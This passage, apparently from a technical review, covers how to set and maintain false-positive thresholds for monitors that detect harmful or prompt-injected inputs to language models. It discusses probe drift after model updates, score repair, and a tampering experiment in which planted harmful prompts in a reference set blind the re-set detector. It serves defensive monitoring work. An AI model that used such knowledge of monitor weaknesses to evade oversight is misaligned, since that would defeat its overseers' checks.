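How much this drift would matter in practice is still unknown. Wen and colleagues measured how clean scores moved between tasks, but they did not report the FPR at a threshold carried from one task to another. In their main experiments, clean replies averaged around 0.65 and triggered ones usually far lower, so a loose threshold between the two might still work after a change of task. A strict threshold would leave less room for drift. Even on the conversations they built it for, the detector flagged between 3.3% and 9.7% of clean replies at the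 threshold that caught 95% of triggered ones.

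## Setting the threshold from benign data at each release

Berlin's answer to score drift is to reset the threshold, using only benign data, each time a new version of the detector goes live. A blog post from Cisco, where Berlin works, illustrates the aim with a customer whose detector flags 1 in 1,000 harmless requests. After an update, the detector should still flag 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000.

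Attacks are left out of the calculation mainly because nobody has a representative sample of them. The harmful examples in a training set come from past attacks, so a threshold that catches 90% of last year's attacks may catch far fewer of next month's. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) responds to the same problem by building the detector itself from safe examples only. It measures how unusual the model's internal states are for a given input. On all six models tested, however, an ordinary probe trained on labelled harmful examples separated safe from unsafe inputs better. On Llama-3 its AUROC was 0.972, against 0.937 for the best detector built without such examples. Past attacks are therefore still useful for training a detector, even if they are a poor basis for predicting what share of future attacks it will catch.

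Benign data is much easier to collect than harmful data. The example service with a million items a day collects enough benign items in under two hours to estimate an FPR of 0.1% to within about a quarter of its value. Harmful items are mixed in with the rest, and someone has to find and label them before the operator can estimate the TPR.

Holding the FPR fixed also makes versions easier to compare. If the old and new detectors both flag 0.1% of benign traffic, the one that catches more attacks is better, and a developer cannot make a new version look better by letting it flag more. Berlin sets the FPR during calibration, then separately compares TPRs at that FPR to decide whether the new version is good enough to release.

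### The threshold rule and its proof

Suppose an operator wants to flag at most a share a of benign items, and has n benign items that the developers did not use to train the detector. The operator scores all n with the new version, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and calculates

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The k-th lowest score is the threshold, and the detector flags anything that scores strictly above it. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use this rule for a detector of adversarial images, which are pictures altered to fool an image classifier.

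The proof needs only one assumption, that the n calibration items and the next benign item are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Put the next item's score together with the n calibration scores and rank all n + 1. If there are no ties, the next item is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 places. The detector flags it only if it scores above at least k of the calibration items, which means that it holds one of the top n + 1 − k places. So

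P(flag) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).

Because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − a), the numerator is at most (n + 1)a, and the probability is at most a. Ties can only lower this probability, since the detector doesn't flag an item that scores exactly at the threshold.

With 1,000 benign items and a target false-positive rate of 1%, (n + 1)(1 − a) is 990.99, which rounds up to k = 991. The threshold is the 991st-lowest score, which is the tenth-highest. The chance that the next benign item scores above it is 10/1001, or 0.999%.

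The proof holds for any score distribution and any detector, good or bad. A detector that scored items at random would also have the right FPR, but it would catch only 1% of the harmful items. The proof does require calibration data that was not used for training. A detector tends to score the benign items it was trained on lower than new ones, so a threshold set on training items would be too low.

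If n is too small, k exceeds n and there is no kth-smallest score, so the rule sets the threshold at infinity and the detector flags nothing. This happens with 50 benign items and a 1% target, for example, where k is 51. A 1% target requires at least 99 benign items, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest score among them.

### How far a single threshold can miss

The bound on the FPR holds on average over possible calibration sets, but an operator sets the threshold from only one. The true FPR at that threshold may be well above or below the target.

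We can see how far by replacing each benign score with the share of all benign traffic that scores higher. If there are no ties, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any detector. The FPR at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores therefore behaves like the tenth-smallest of 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution. Its mean is 0.999%, and 95% of the time it falls between about 0.48% and 1.70%. In the service with a million items a day, the same procedure could give anywhere from about 4,800 to 17,000 false alarms a day, and the operator could not tell from the calibration data where in that range the number would fall.

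The true FPR is above 1% for about 46% of calibration sets. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) show the same problem in a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 points, about half of them benign. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the benign points exceeded. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR of 5% or less. Cross-validation, which averages the FPR over five subsets of the data, did no better.

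The FPR can vary between releases even when the operator resets the threshold each time to keep it constant. If the operator draws a new set of 1,000 benign items for each release, one release might have an FPR of 0.7% and the next 1.4%, although nothing has gone wrong. Reusing the same items should make the rates more alike, because two versions that rank the items similarly will have similar errors, but it would not bring either rate closer to the 1% target.

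### Limiting the chance of exceeding the target

Neyman-Pearson classification minimises missed detections subject to a cap on false alarms. It uses a stricter rule, which limits the probability that the true FPR exceeds the target. The operator chooses a target a and a tolerance δ, often 5%, and picks the lowest threshold that keeps this probability at or below δ.

The calculation uses the score that exactly a share a of benign traffic exceeds. Call it q. The k-th lowest calibration score is too low a threshold only if it falls below q, and that happens only if at least k of the n calibration scores fall below q. Each score does so with probability 1 − a. If the items are independent, the number that do so follows a binomial distribution, which gives the bound that Tong and colleagues use:

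P(FPR > a) ≤ Σ C(n, j)(1 − a)^j a^(n − j), summed from j = k to n.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The operator takes the smallest k for which the sum is at most δ.

With 1,000 benign items, a 1% target and a δ of 5%, the rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. The chance that the true FPR is above 1% drops from 46% to 2.9%, but the average FPR also drops, to 0.5%, so the detector catches less. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.5% reduces the TPR from 75% to 66%. This loss shrinks with more data. With 10,000 benign items, the rule sets the threshold at the 84th-highest score, and the average FPR is 0.84%.

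The rule also needs a minimum number of items. The most cautious threshold that the data can supply is the highest calibration score, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that if this one cannot meet the bound, no lower one can. The highest score is too low only if all n scores fall below q, which has probability (1 − a)^n. Setting this to at most δ gives

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − a).

At 95% confidence, a false-positive rate (FPR) target of 1% requires at least 299 benign items, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 2,995. With exactly 299 items, the threshold is the highest benign score and the average FPR is 0.33%, only about a third of the 1% target. Collecting the minimum therefore usually makes the threshold stricter than the target requires.

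Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, applied this kind of threshold to cameras that look for manufacturing flaws. Deng set each threshold from 150 images of flawless parts. At 95% confidence, that many images can't support a target FPR below 1.98%, such as 1%, so Deng used 10%. For one detector of flaws in magnetic tiles, the FPR averaged 7.5% over three random splits of the data but reached 12.3% in one of them. Each threshold had a 3% chance of giving an FPR above the target, so one such result among several is not surprising.

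Detection varied more. Another of Deng's detectors caught between 45.5% and 87.9% of small flaws, depending on how the images were divided, while its AUROC changed by only about 0.006. The divisions changed the detector's reference images as well as the calibration images, so the threshold may not explain all of the difference. Still, an operator who calibrated this detector once on 150 images would have little idea how many flaws it would catch.

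### How many benign items are enough

Meeting the minimum for a guarantee does not make the FPR precise. For that, Berlin gives a simple planning rule. If n benign items have a true FPR of p, the 95% interval around the measured rate is about

p ± 2√(p(1 − p)/n).

Setting the half-width to r times p, and ignoring the factor 1 − p because p is small, gives n ≈ 4/(r²p). For a precision of 50% either way, r is 0.5 and n is about 16/p, which means the operator needs about 16 benign items above the threshold. The standard deviation of such a count is about 4, so two standard deviations are half of 16. In the earlier example, only ten of the 1,000 items were above a 1% threshold, which is why the FPR was so uncertain.

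The table's second and third columns give the smallest sample for which a finite threshold exists under each rule. The last two columns give Berlin's approximation.

| Target FPR | Average FPR within target | 95% confidence that FPR is within target | Precision of ±50% | Precision of ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 160 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 320 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 1,600 | 40,000 |
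| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 16,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 160,000 | 4 million |

A service that handles a million items a day can collect any of these samples within a few days. A company that sells a detector to small customers may have trouble collecting the samples in the bottom rows, particularly if privacy rules stop it from keeping their traffic. Even a large service needs some assurance that its items are benign, because a few harmful ones with very high scores can shift a strict threshold.

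Refining the formula does not make up for too little data. With 50,000 benign items and a 0.1% target, Berlin's correction for the position of each ranked score changes the estimated FPR by about 0.6%, while the sampling error is about 28%.

### Calibrating every threshold at once

Users of the same detector often want different thresholds. A security team may want to block only the most suspicious requests, while a logging tool records anything slightly unusual. Berlin's calibrator, described in July 2026, serves all of them by converting raw scores to a scale on which each value corresponds to a fixed false positive rate (FPR).

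Before a release, the developer scores a large set of benign items with the new version and sorts the scores. Each score's rank from the top gives an estimated FPR. With 59,706 items, for example, the 60th-highest score corresponds to an FPR of about 0.1%. The calibrator interpolates between the ranked scores to find a raw threshold for any FPR in the range. It maps each FPR to a fixed scale, where 0.30 always means 1% and 0.50 always means 0.1%. The developer ships this conversion from raw to calibrated scores with the detector, in a file smaller than 200 kilobytes. A customer who blocks everything above 0.50 can keep that setting through every update, even though the raw threshold changes.

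Berlin tested the method on the card-fraud data, fitting the calibrator on 59,706 legitimate transactions and measuring the FPR on another 139,315.

| Calibrated score | Target FPR | Raw score | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.0008 | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 0.0036 | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.0207 | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.9993 | 0.0093% |

The measured rates are close to their targets, although the last one comes from only 13 transactions and has a 95% interval of 0.0050% to 0.0160%. Customers would want a conversion because they couldn't guess how much the raw score has to change to reach a given FPR, and the amounts would differ for a retrained detector. Here, going from an FPR of 1% to 0.1% takes a change of 0.017 in the raw score, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes 0.98.

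The scale extends beyond the data and includes a value for an FPR of 0.001%, although fewer than one of the 59,706 benign items would be expected to score above that threshold. The calibrator fills in this part of the scale by extending a straight line from the two highest scores, which Berlin says adds no statistical evidence. By the 16/p rule, the developer would need to calibrate on about 1.6 million benign items to support a customer's threshold at that FPR.

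The test also does not cover the situation the method is meant for. Berlin calibrated only one version of the detector and split a single dataset at random, which makes the calibration and test transactions exchangeable by design. A fuller test would use prompts or replies instead of card payments, retrain the detector, calibrate the new version, and measure its FPR on later traffic.

This method depends on benign traffic staying much the same between calibration and use, an assumption that Berlin and Cisco both state. The assumption is plausible for an established service, but it fails when a developer's calibration data never resembled the customer's traffic, as with the thresholds set on Dolly and applied to real users' messages. Cisco says that calibration does not replace fresh benign data, drift monitoring or tests of detection.

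Even on a shared scale, the combined FPR of several detectors depends on how often they flag the same benign requests. If a prompt-injection detector and a data-leak detector both block at 0.50, each flags 0.1% of benign requests, and together they flag between 0.1% and 0.2%. Cisco advises measuring the FPR of such combinations separately.

### What counts as one alarm

A detector that checks every reply in a conversation, or every token in a long reply, has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it checks twenty replies in a harmless conversation and each has an independent 1% chance of triggering it, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An operator who interrupts or bans a user after a single alarm would do so in nearly one in five harmless twenty-reply conversations, even though the detector is correctly calibrated to 1% per reply.

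Replies in the same conversation are not independent, so the true figure will differ. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without knowing how the checks depend on each other, we can say only that the figure lies between the rate for a single check (here 1%) and that rate multiplied by the number of checks (here 20%). More data on single replies would not narrow this range.

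The solution is to decide, before calibrating, what counts as one alarm. If false alarms are counted per conversation, the operator records the highest score in each benign conversation and applies the threshold rule to those scores. The dependence between replies then doesn't matter, because the calibration conversations have the same kind of dependence as future ones. However, the calibration sample is smaller, since 1,000 conversations of 20 replies each supply 1,000 scores instead of 20,000.

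Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested this approach on generated text. A separate model, called a verifier, scores the output at each step as it appears, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score crosses the threshold. A false alarm is a safe sequence in which this happens at least once. Their simpler method, conformal risk control, keeps the average false-alarm rate within a target ε. Given n safe calibration sequences, it uses the most sensitive threshold for which

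(number of safe sequences flagged + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 1,000 sequences and a 1% target, this allows nine false alarms in the calibration set, so the threshold is the tenth-highest of the sequences' peak scores, as before. Their other method, like the Neyman-Pearson rule, limits the chance of exceeding the target. It does this with an upper confidence bound and is similarly more cautious.

They tried both methods on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, where a wrong answer counted as unsafe, and on two collections of harmful text. The false-alarm rates stayed within the guarantees throughout. The share of unsafe sequences caught varied much more because it depended on the verifier. It was close to 100% on the FineHarm dataset, where the verifier had been fine-tuned to find harmful text token by token. With Llama Guard as the verifier, it stayed below 80% on Anthropic's red-teaming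 conversations, in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, gives approximate figures for one setting. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, a simple threshold set by conformal risk control caught about 32% of the harmful red-teaming conversations, while a more elaborate monitor that models the scores at each step caught about 54%. The simple threshold raised its alarms earlier, after about 26% of the conversation on average instead of 55%. A 20% limit is far too loose for a busy service, and at a 1% limit the simple threshold could catch at most about 32%.

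The mathematics experiment shows even more clearly that the guarantee does not depend on the detector's quality. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the generating model's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation, the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% target fell from over 90% to about 50%. Calibration still controlled the false alarms, but it could not make up for information missing from the scores.

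The guarantee assumes that the calibration sequences and the future ones come from the same distribution, so it would no longer hold if the traffic changed. It also covers only the overall false alarm rate. Because one threshold applies at every step, long conversations have more chances to cross it than short ones, so the users who have them could receive most of the false alarms.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling external tools, a single output may still be too small a unit, because one task can involve many outputs or several attempts. Gao tested activation probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool's result contains a planted instruction. The probes read the agent's internal states after it received the result and before it acted. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. Two thresholds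 intended for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases, which Gao describes as a mismatch between calibration and test. Another probe, with an AUROC of 0.922, caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt when its threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao labels this test as having too little support because the plan required at least 40 such cases.

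On a second benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.874, but only 23 independent benign units were available for calibration. Bounding the FPR at 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29. Even a threshold at the highest of the 23 scores would only bound it at about 12%, so Gao set no threshold. Without one, the detector raised no false alarms, but Gao declined to report the resulting FPR of zero as a success.

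With 23 units and a 10% target, the rule for the average FPR would have set the threshold at the second-highest score, which gives an average FPR of 8.3%. But the true FPR at that threshold would follow a Beta(2, 22) distribution, with a 95% range of about 1% to 22%. An operator could hardly plan staffing around a range that wide, and it is better to know in advance that the data cannot support the target. Counting every attempt or step as a separate benign item would make the sample look large enough, but the confidence level would be wrong because related items are not independent.

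### Re-setting the threshold after a model update

After a language model is updated, the scores used to set an activation probe's threshold are no longer exchangeable with the scores the probe now produces. Running the same benign prompts through the new model and scoring them again can correct this.

Shire and Kim tried this on the first nine of their 18 comparisons, in which the FPR under the frozen threshold had risen by a factor of 1.6 to 17.4. They ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through each updated model, left the probe unchanged, and computed a new 1% threshold from the scores. The average FPR returned to 0.98 to 1.02 times its target. With 1,000 fresh prompts from the same population, it was 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. When Shire and Kim used small neural networks instead of linear probes, re-setting the threshold brought the FPR to between half and twice its target in all nine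 comparisons.

The figures of 0.96 to 1.02 are averages over 1,000 redivisions of the prompts, which means that the re-set has little tendency to land too high or too low. A single re-set can miss the target by much more than 4%, because it relies on the ten highest of 1,000 scores. An operator who does it once can expect an FPR anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. That is a large improvement on 15%, but getting reliably within 10% of the target would take tens of thousands of prompts.

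The first nine comparisons also did not include the update that made a detector fail open. The threshold rule works the same way whether scores have moved up or down, so resetting the threshold would presumably restore the FPR after that update too, but Shire and Kim do not report this case.

Yun and colleagues found much the same with an image detector that stayed fixed while its benign inputs changed. With 5,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the FPR on 5,000 other images was 5.58%, a difference chance can easily explain at that sample size. When the benign images changed severely, the original threshold could flag too many of them. Recalibrating on images from the new distribution brought the FPR back to between 4.50% and 5.36% for all five changes they tried.

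Re-setting a probe's threshold takes one pass of 1,000 prompts through the updated model and no new labels. It requires the prompts themselves, so an operator who kept only their scores, perhaps to avoid storing users' messages, would have to collect new ones. The prompts must resemble the traffic the detector will see and be out of attackers' reach. Shire and Kim also stress that the re-set restores only the FPR, and that the TPR at that rate depends on the updated model.

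Recalibrating at each release corrects the threshold for the new scorer and for the benign traffic in the calibration set. But if users start asking for different things a week later, the FPR can change again, and an operator who recalibrates only at releases won't correct it until the next one.

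## Keeping the threshold and repairing the scores

After an update, an operator can also keep the threshold and correct the scores, or retrain the detector if the scores can't be corrected.

A fixed threshold is easy to audit. If the written rule has been "block everything above 0.9" for two years, a change in the flag rate must come from the scores or the traffic. If staff reset the threshold at every release, an auditor also needs each past value and the benign items used to set it.

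Re-setting a threshold can also be a response to sampling noise rather than real damage. In the five Aegis updates where Shire and Kim could not distinguish damage at the 1% target from sampling noise, an operator who re-set the threshold on another 1,000 prompts might have replaced one noisy threshold with another. However, the average FPR in those five cases still rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2, which weakens this argument.

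Tampering is a more serious concern. Shire and Kim filled 10 of the 1,000 places in a benign reference set with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest. This pushed a 1% threshold above every benign score, and the re-set detector flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. The same kind of tampering had little effect on realignment, a repair that maps the new model's internal states back to the old ones. The tampering changed the repaired FPR by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 tests. The two experiments are not directly comparable because they measured different error rates. Still, a map fitted to all 1,000 prompts should depend less on any ten of them than a threshold does.

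### How often updates break a frozen probe

Duan published the main benchmark for this approach in June 2026. It covers two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four kinds of probe, which detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them. Duan trained linear probes on each model's internal state at the last token of each prompt, then ran held-out prompts through updated versions of the model without changing the probes.

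Five of the twelve updates quantised the model. Three added LoRA weights trained on general instructions, refusals or the removal of personal information, and three more merged those weights into the model. The last, QLoRA, trained LoRA weights on a model already quantised to 4 bits.

Before the full run, Duan set the two AUROC criteria for a stale probe, which head the last two columns of the table. Only probes that started with an AUROC of 0.75 or above counted. Each case in the table is one combination of model, probe type, update, layer and training sample.

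| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
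| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning often damaged the probes, while quantisation rarely did. Separate and merged LoRA weights had almost the same effect, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the operator serves them. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that tell unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes.

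These figures come from prompts. Duan also probed the model's states on replies in a smaller check of 12 cases, and AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 on prompts. Detectors of model outputs may therefore be more fragile than most of this research suggests, but 12 cases is a small sample.

Duan's results also give a good reason to repair scores. For the harmfulness probes, the median fall across all updates was 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in TPR at a 1% FPR. For the high-stakes probes, which Duan tested on artificial examples, the median falls were 0.014 and nearly 12 points. These TPRs already use a separate threshold for each version of the model, so re-setting the threshold would not recover the lost detections.

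To help operators decide which probes to check first, Duan trained predictors to estimate changes in AUROC from information available before an update is evaluated. For kinds of update, probe or model left out of training, the predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.67 to 0.72 with the actual ones. The best simple averages of past results reached 0.58 to 0.64. Duan recommends using the predictor to set priorities, not to replace measurement.

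### Mapping new states back to old ones

A probe can fail after a model update even when the information it needs is still present. Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers and the probe's score is the first. If an update swaps the numbers, the probe reads the wrong one and may rank outputs no better than chance. Swapping them back restores every score. Real updates change the state in more complicated ways, but when Duan retrained probes on the updated states in 42 cases, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information had moved rather than disappeared.

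Realignment estimates how to move it back. The operator runs the same prompts through both versions of the model, which gives pairs of states, hᵢ from the old version and h′ᵢ from the new one. The operator then looks for a matrix A that brings each Ah′ᵢ close to hᵢ. A ridge map, in its usual form, minimises

Σ‖Ah′ᵢ − hᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖²,

where the second term penalises large entries in A, to limit overfitting. An orthogonal Procrustes map minimises only the first term, but A must be a rotation or reflection, so it cannot stretch or shrink the states. In service, the detector applies A to each new state and passes the result to the old probe. The operator needs no labels, but does need the old model or its stored states.

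Duan tried realignment on 216 cases. In 105 of them the probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, because a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90, but many repairs did much better. The personal-information probes had an AUROC of 0.855 before the update and lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on matching each prompt's old and new states.

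### Re-estimating means and spreads

Restandardisation is a simpler repair that adjusts each number in the state separately. Developers often standardise a linear probe's inputs by subtracting each feature's mean, mⱼ, and dividing by its standard deviation, sⱼ:

score = b + Σ wⱼ(hⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ.

After an update, the operator re-estimates every mⱼ and sⱼ on the new model and keeps the weights, the constant b and the threshold. This reverses a shift or stretch in individual features, but not a rotation that mixes them.

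Shire and Kim tested it on their first nine comparisons. When they used the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful, the FPR returned to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. Across the seven updates tested on Aegis, correcting the means alone gave about three quarters of the improvement.

The results depend heavily on the mix of prompts. When 1% of the prompts were harmful, as in live traffic, the FPR was 4.7 to 24.4 times its target. Benign prompts alone also produced far too many false alarms. In eight of the nine comparisons, repairing the scores with either mix was worse than not repairing them.

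Suppose a probe has a single feature that follows N(0,1) for benign prompts and N(3,1) for harmful ones. In a balanced training set, the feature's mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 1.8, so a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts sits about 0.46 standard deviations above the mean. If the operator re-estimates the mean and standard deviation on benign prompts only, they become 0 and 1. The same threshold then flags every prompt whose feature exceeds 0.46, including about 32% of benign ones, even though the model has not changed. An operator who plans to restandardise should therefore keep the probe's training prompts.

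### Building a portable probe

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make probes that survive a change of model without repair. They describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of 300 to 600 examples, which they call anchors. For input x and anchor aⱼ, the feature is

arccos(h(x)·h(aⱼ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aⱼ)‖)).

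These angles are the same in two models if one model's states are a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other's. The models can also differ in size, because the probe has one input per anchor. Bakker and Louizos prefer to join the states from several layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, which avoids matching layers between models.

They tested these probes on XSTest prompts, using two sizes of Qwen2.5 that they fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 of AUROC on average, depending on the update, while anchored probes lost 0.001 to 0.042.

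The anchors may not be the only reason the successful probes worked, because those probes also combined six layers, whereas each ordinary probe used one. Anchored probes that used a single layer did worse than ordinary probes after every fine-tune of the larger model, losing 0.065 to 0.130. The successful probes also compared the updated model's states with the anchors' old states, so the argument about rotated copies does not explain their stability. Under that argument, the anchors should be run through the updated model as well, but doing so did not reliably help.

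Moving a probe to an entirely different model is harder. In a test on generated replies to BeaverTails prompts, anchored probes averaged an AUROC of 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 when moved to another model in the same pool. On GPT-OSS-20B, which was outside the pool, the AUROC was 0.575, but that estimate is rough because few of the newer models' replies were unsafe.

In a related test, Bakker and Louizos asked models whether their own replies were safe and trained probes to predict the correct answer. Applying these probes to another model lowered AUROC from 0.941 to 0.840 and lowered the TPR at a 10% FPR even more, from 82.2% to 60.5%. The 60.5% figure assumes a threshold that gives a 10% FPR on the new model, which the old threshold may not do.

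### When the ranking is lost

Neither a new threshold nor a constant added to the scores can help if harmful and benign items have the same distribution of scores.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated a collapse of this kind. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments written by people, using embeddings (vectors that represent a text) from two small Qwen models. They added random noise to the embeddings, rescaled them to length 1, and scored them with the same classifier. With noise of standard deviation 0.028 in each dimension, AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who monitored confidence could easily have missed the failure.

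Sahoo and colleagues describe their simulated drift, noise of 0.02, as a turn of about one degree, but their formula implies about 31 degrees. It adds independent noise to each of 896 dimensions, so the total noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with an embedding length of 1. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may cause different drift, and the public updates that Shire and Kim tested barely changed AUROC. Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse after adding the same vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because such a shift should change every score by nearly the same amount and leave the ranking almost intact.

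The random-noise experiment shows that realignment cannot remove noise that differs from one input to the next. Realignment applies the same map to every input, so it can reverse only a change that all inputs share. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier at every model update. Retraining can use whatever information the new states still contain, but it produces new scores, so the operator would still have to choose a new threshold.

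### The false-positive rate after a repair

Duan used AUROC to decide which probes needed repair and to judge whether the repair had worked. Shire and Kim checked both steps against the FPR at the frozen threshold.

They first turned Duan's two criteria into a rule for raising an alarm. The rule flagged two of the 156 combinations of update and layer. Both flags were correct, but they covered only 1.9% of the combinations in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved. Label-free checks that estimate the FPR directly caught more than 90% of these combinations.

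The low figure is unsurprising because Duan did not design the criteria to find misplaced thresholds. LoRA fine-tuning also damaged the ranking more in Duan's benchmark, where the median fall in AUROC was 0.037, than in Shire and Kim's nine fine-tunes, where it was about 0.009. Shire and Kim could not explain the difference. It may be because Duan probed the last token, while Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt. When they repeated three of their comparisons at the last token, AUROC fell by as much as 0.048.

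They then tested whether realignment restores the FPR. Duan does not specify how to fit the map, so they tried ridge and Procrustes maps, each fitted on 1,000 stored benign prompts. The table shows how often the FPR was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

| Updates | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| First nine comparisons | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second nine comparisons | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
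| Nine LoRA fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

In six of the second set of nine comparisons, the FPR had moved by less than a factor of 1.5 without any repair. The ridge map therefore seems to have pushed some thresholds that had been close to target away from it.

It could have done so by shrinking the scores. A thousand pairs of states cannot fully determine a map in 4,096 dimensions, and the ridge penalty favours small values for entries that the data don't determine. In the earlier example with normal distributions, multiplying every score by 0.8 leaves AUROC at 0.983. But at a threshold of 2.33, the FPR falls from 1% to 0.18% and the TPR from 75% to about 54%. Shire and Kim found mixed support for this explanation. They wrongly predicted how much of the spread of scores each map would preserve, and which map did better depended on how they had trained the probe.

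This is consistent with Duan's 111 repairs. The probes that Shire and Kim realigned had not lost enough AUROC to count as stale, and realignment kept their AUROC high. Duan did not report the FPR at the old threshold. Together, the two results suggest that realignment can restore a damaged ranking without returning the scores to the right place relative to the threshold.

An operator who repairs the scores therefore still has to run benign prompts through the updated model, apply the repair, and measure what share cross the threshold. If the share is wrong, the operator can move the threshold or add a constant to every repaired score. Both corrections flag the same items, so keeping the old threshold affects only the numbers used for the scores and the threshold.

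## Measuring error rates at the deployed threshold

An operator who has promised to flag 1% of harmless items can keep the threshold, measure the share of harmless items it flags now, and reset the threshold only if that share has changed. Shire and Kim recommend this after every update to the underlying model.

Measuring the error rate takes as much compute as re-setting the threshold, because both require one pass of the stored benign prompts through the updated model. The advantage of measuring is stability, since re-setting a threshold that is still right only replaces one sampling error with another. Operators can also keep measuring between releases, when no new version prompts them to recalibrate. However, they must accept some drift. If they re-set the threshold only when the FPR doubles from a target of 1%, the service can run at 1.9% indefinitely.

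### What the flag rate can show

The flag rate is the easiest quantity to monitor because it is already in the logs. With prevalence π,

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

The table applies this to the service with a million items a day.

| Change | Prevalence | TPR | FPR | Flag rate | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70% | 1% | 1.07% | 10,690 |
| FPR doubles | 0.1% | 70% | 2% | 2.07% | 20,680 |
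| TPR halves | 0.1% | 35% | 1% | 1.03% | 10,340 |
| Prevalence rises | 1.55% | 70% | 1% | 2.07% | 20,695 |

Doubling the FPR nearly doubles the flag rate. Halving the TPR lowers the flag rate only from 1.07% to 1.03%, although the detector now misses 650 harmful items a day instead of 300. At this volume, the number of alarms varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100 a day, so a careful analyst might notice a drop of 350. But a fall in the FPR from 1% to 0.965%, which nobody would investigate, would cause the same drop.

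A rise in the flag rate is also ambiguous. The last row has almost the same number of alarms as a doubled FPR, but the detector is working properly and attackers have become 15 times as common. Shire and Kim note that, in general, a flag-rate monitor cannot distinguish a change in the FPR from a change in prevalence unless the operator already knows the prevalence and how the TPR has changed.

A stricter threshold makes a loss of detection more visible in the flag rate, but no easier to distinguish from a fall in the number of attackers. At an FPR of 0.1%, halving either the TPR or the number of attackers cuts the flag rate from 0.170% to 0.135%, a drop of about a fifth.

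*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a defence system for AI agents. The system records each decision with the policy version behind it, tracks the share of requests that each agent's guardrail allows and blocks, and compares the active policy with a "shadow" policy that runs alongside it. Its developers use these figures to find examples worth investigating, but warn that the figures do not estimate false-positive or false-negative rates, which require items with known or independently judged labels. For example, the active and shadow policies may agree on a decision because both are wrong.

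### Re-scoring stored benign items

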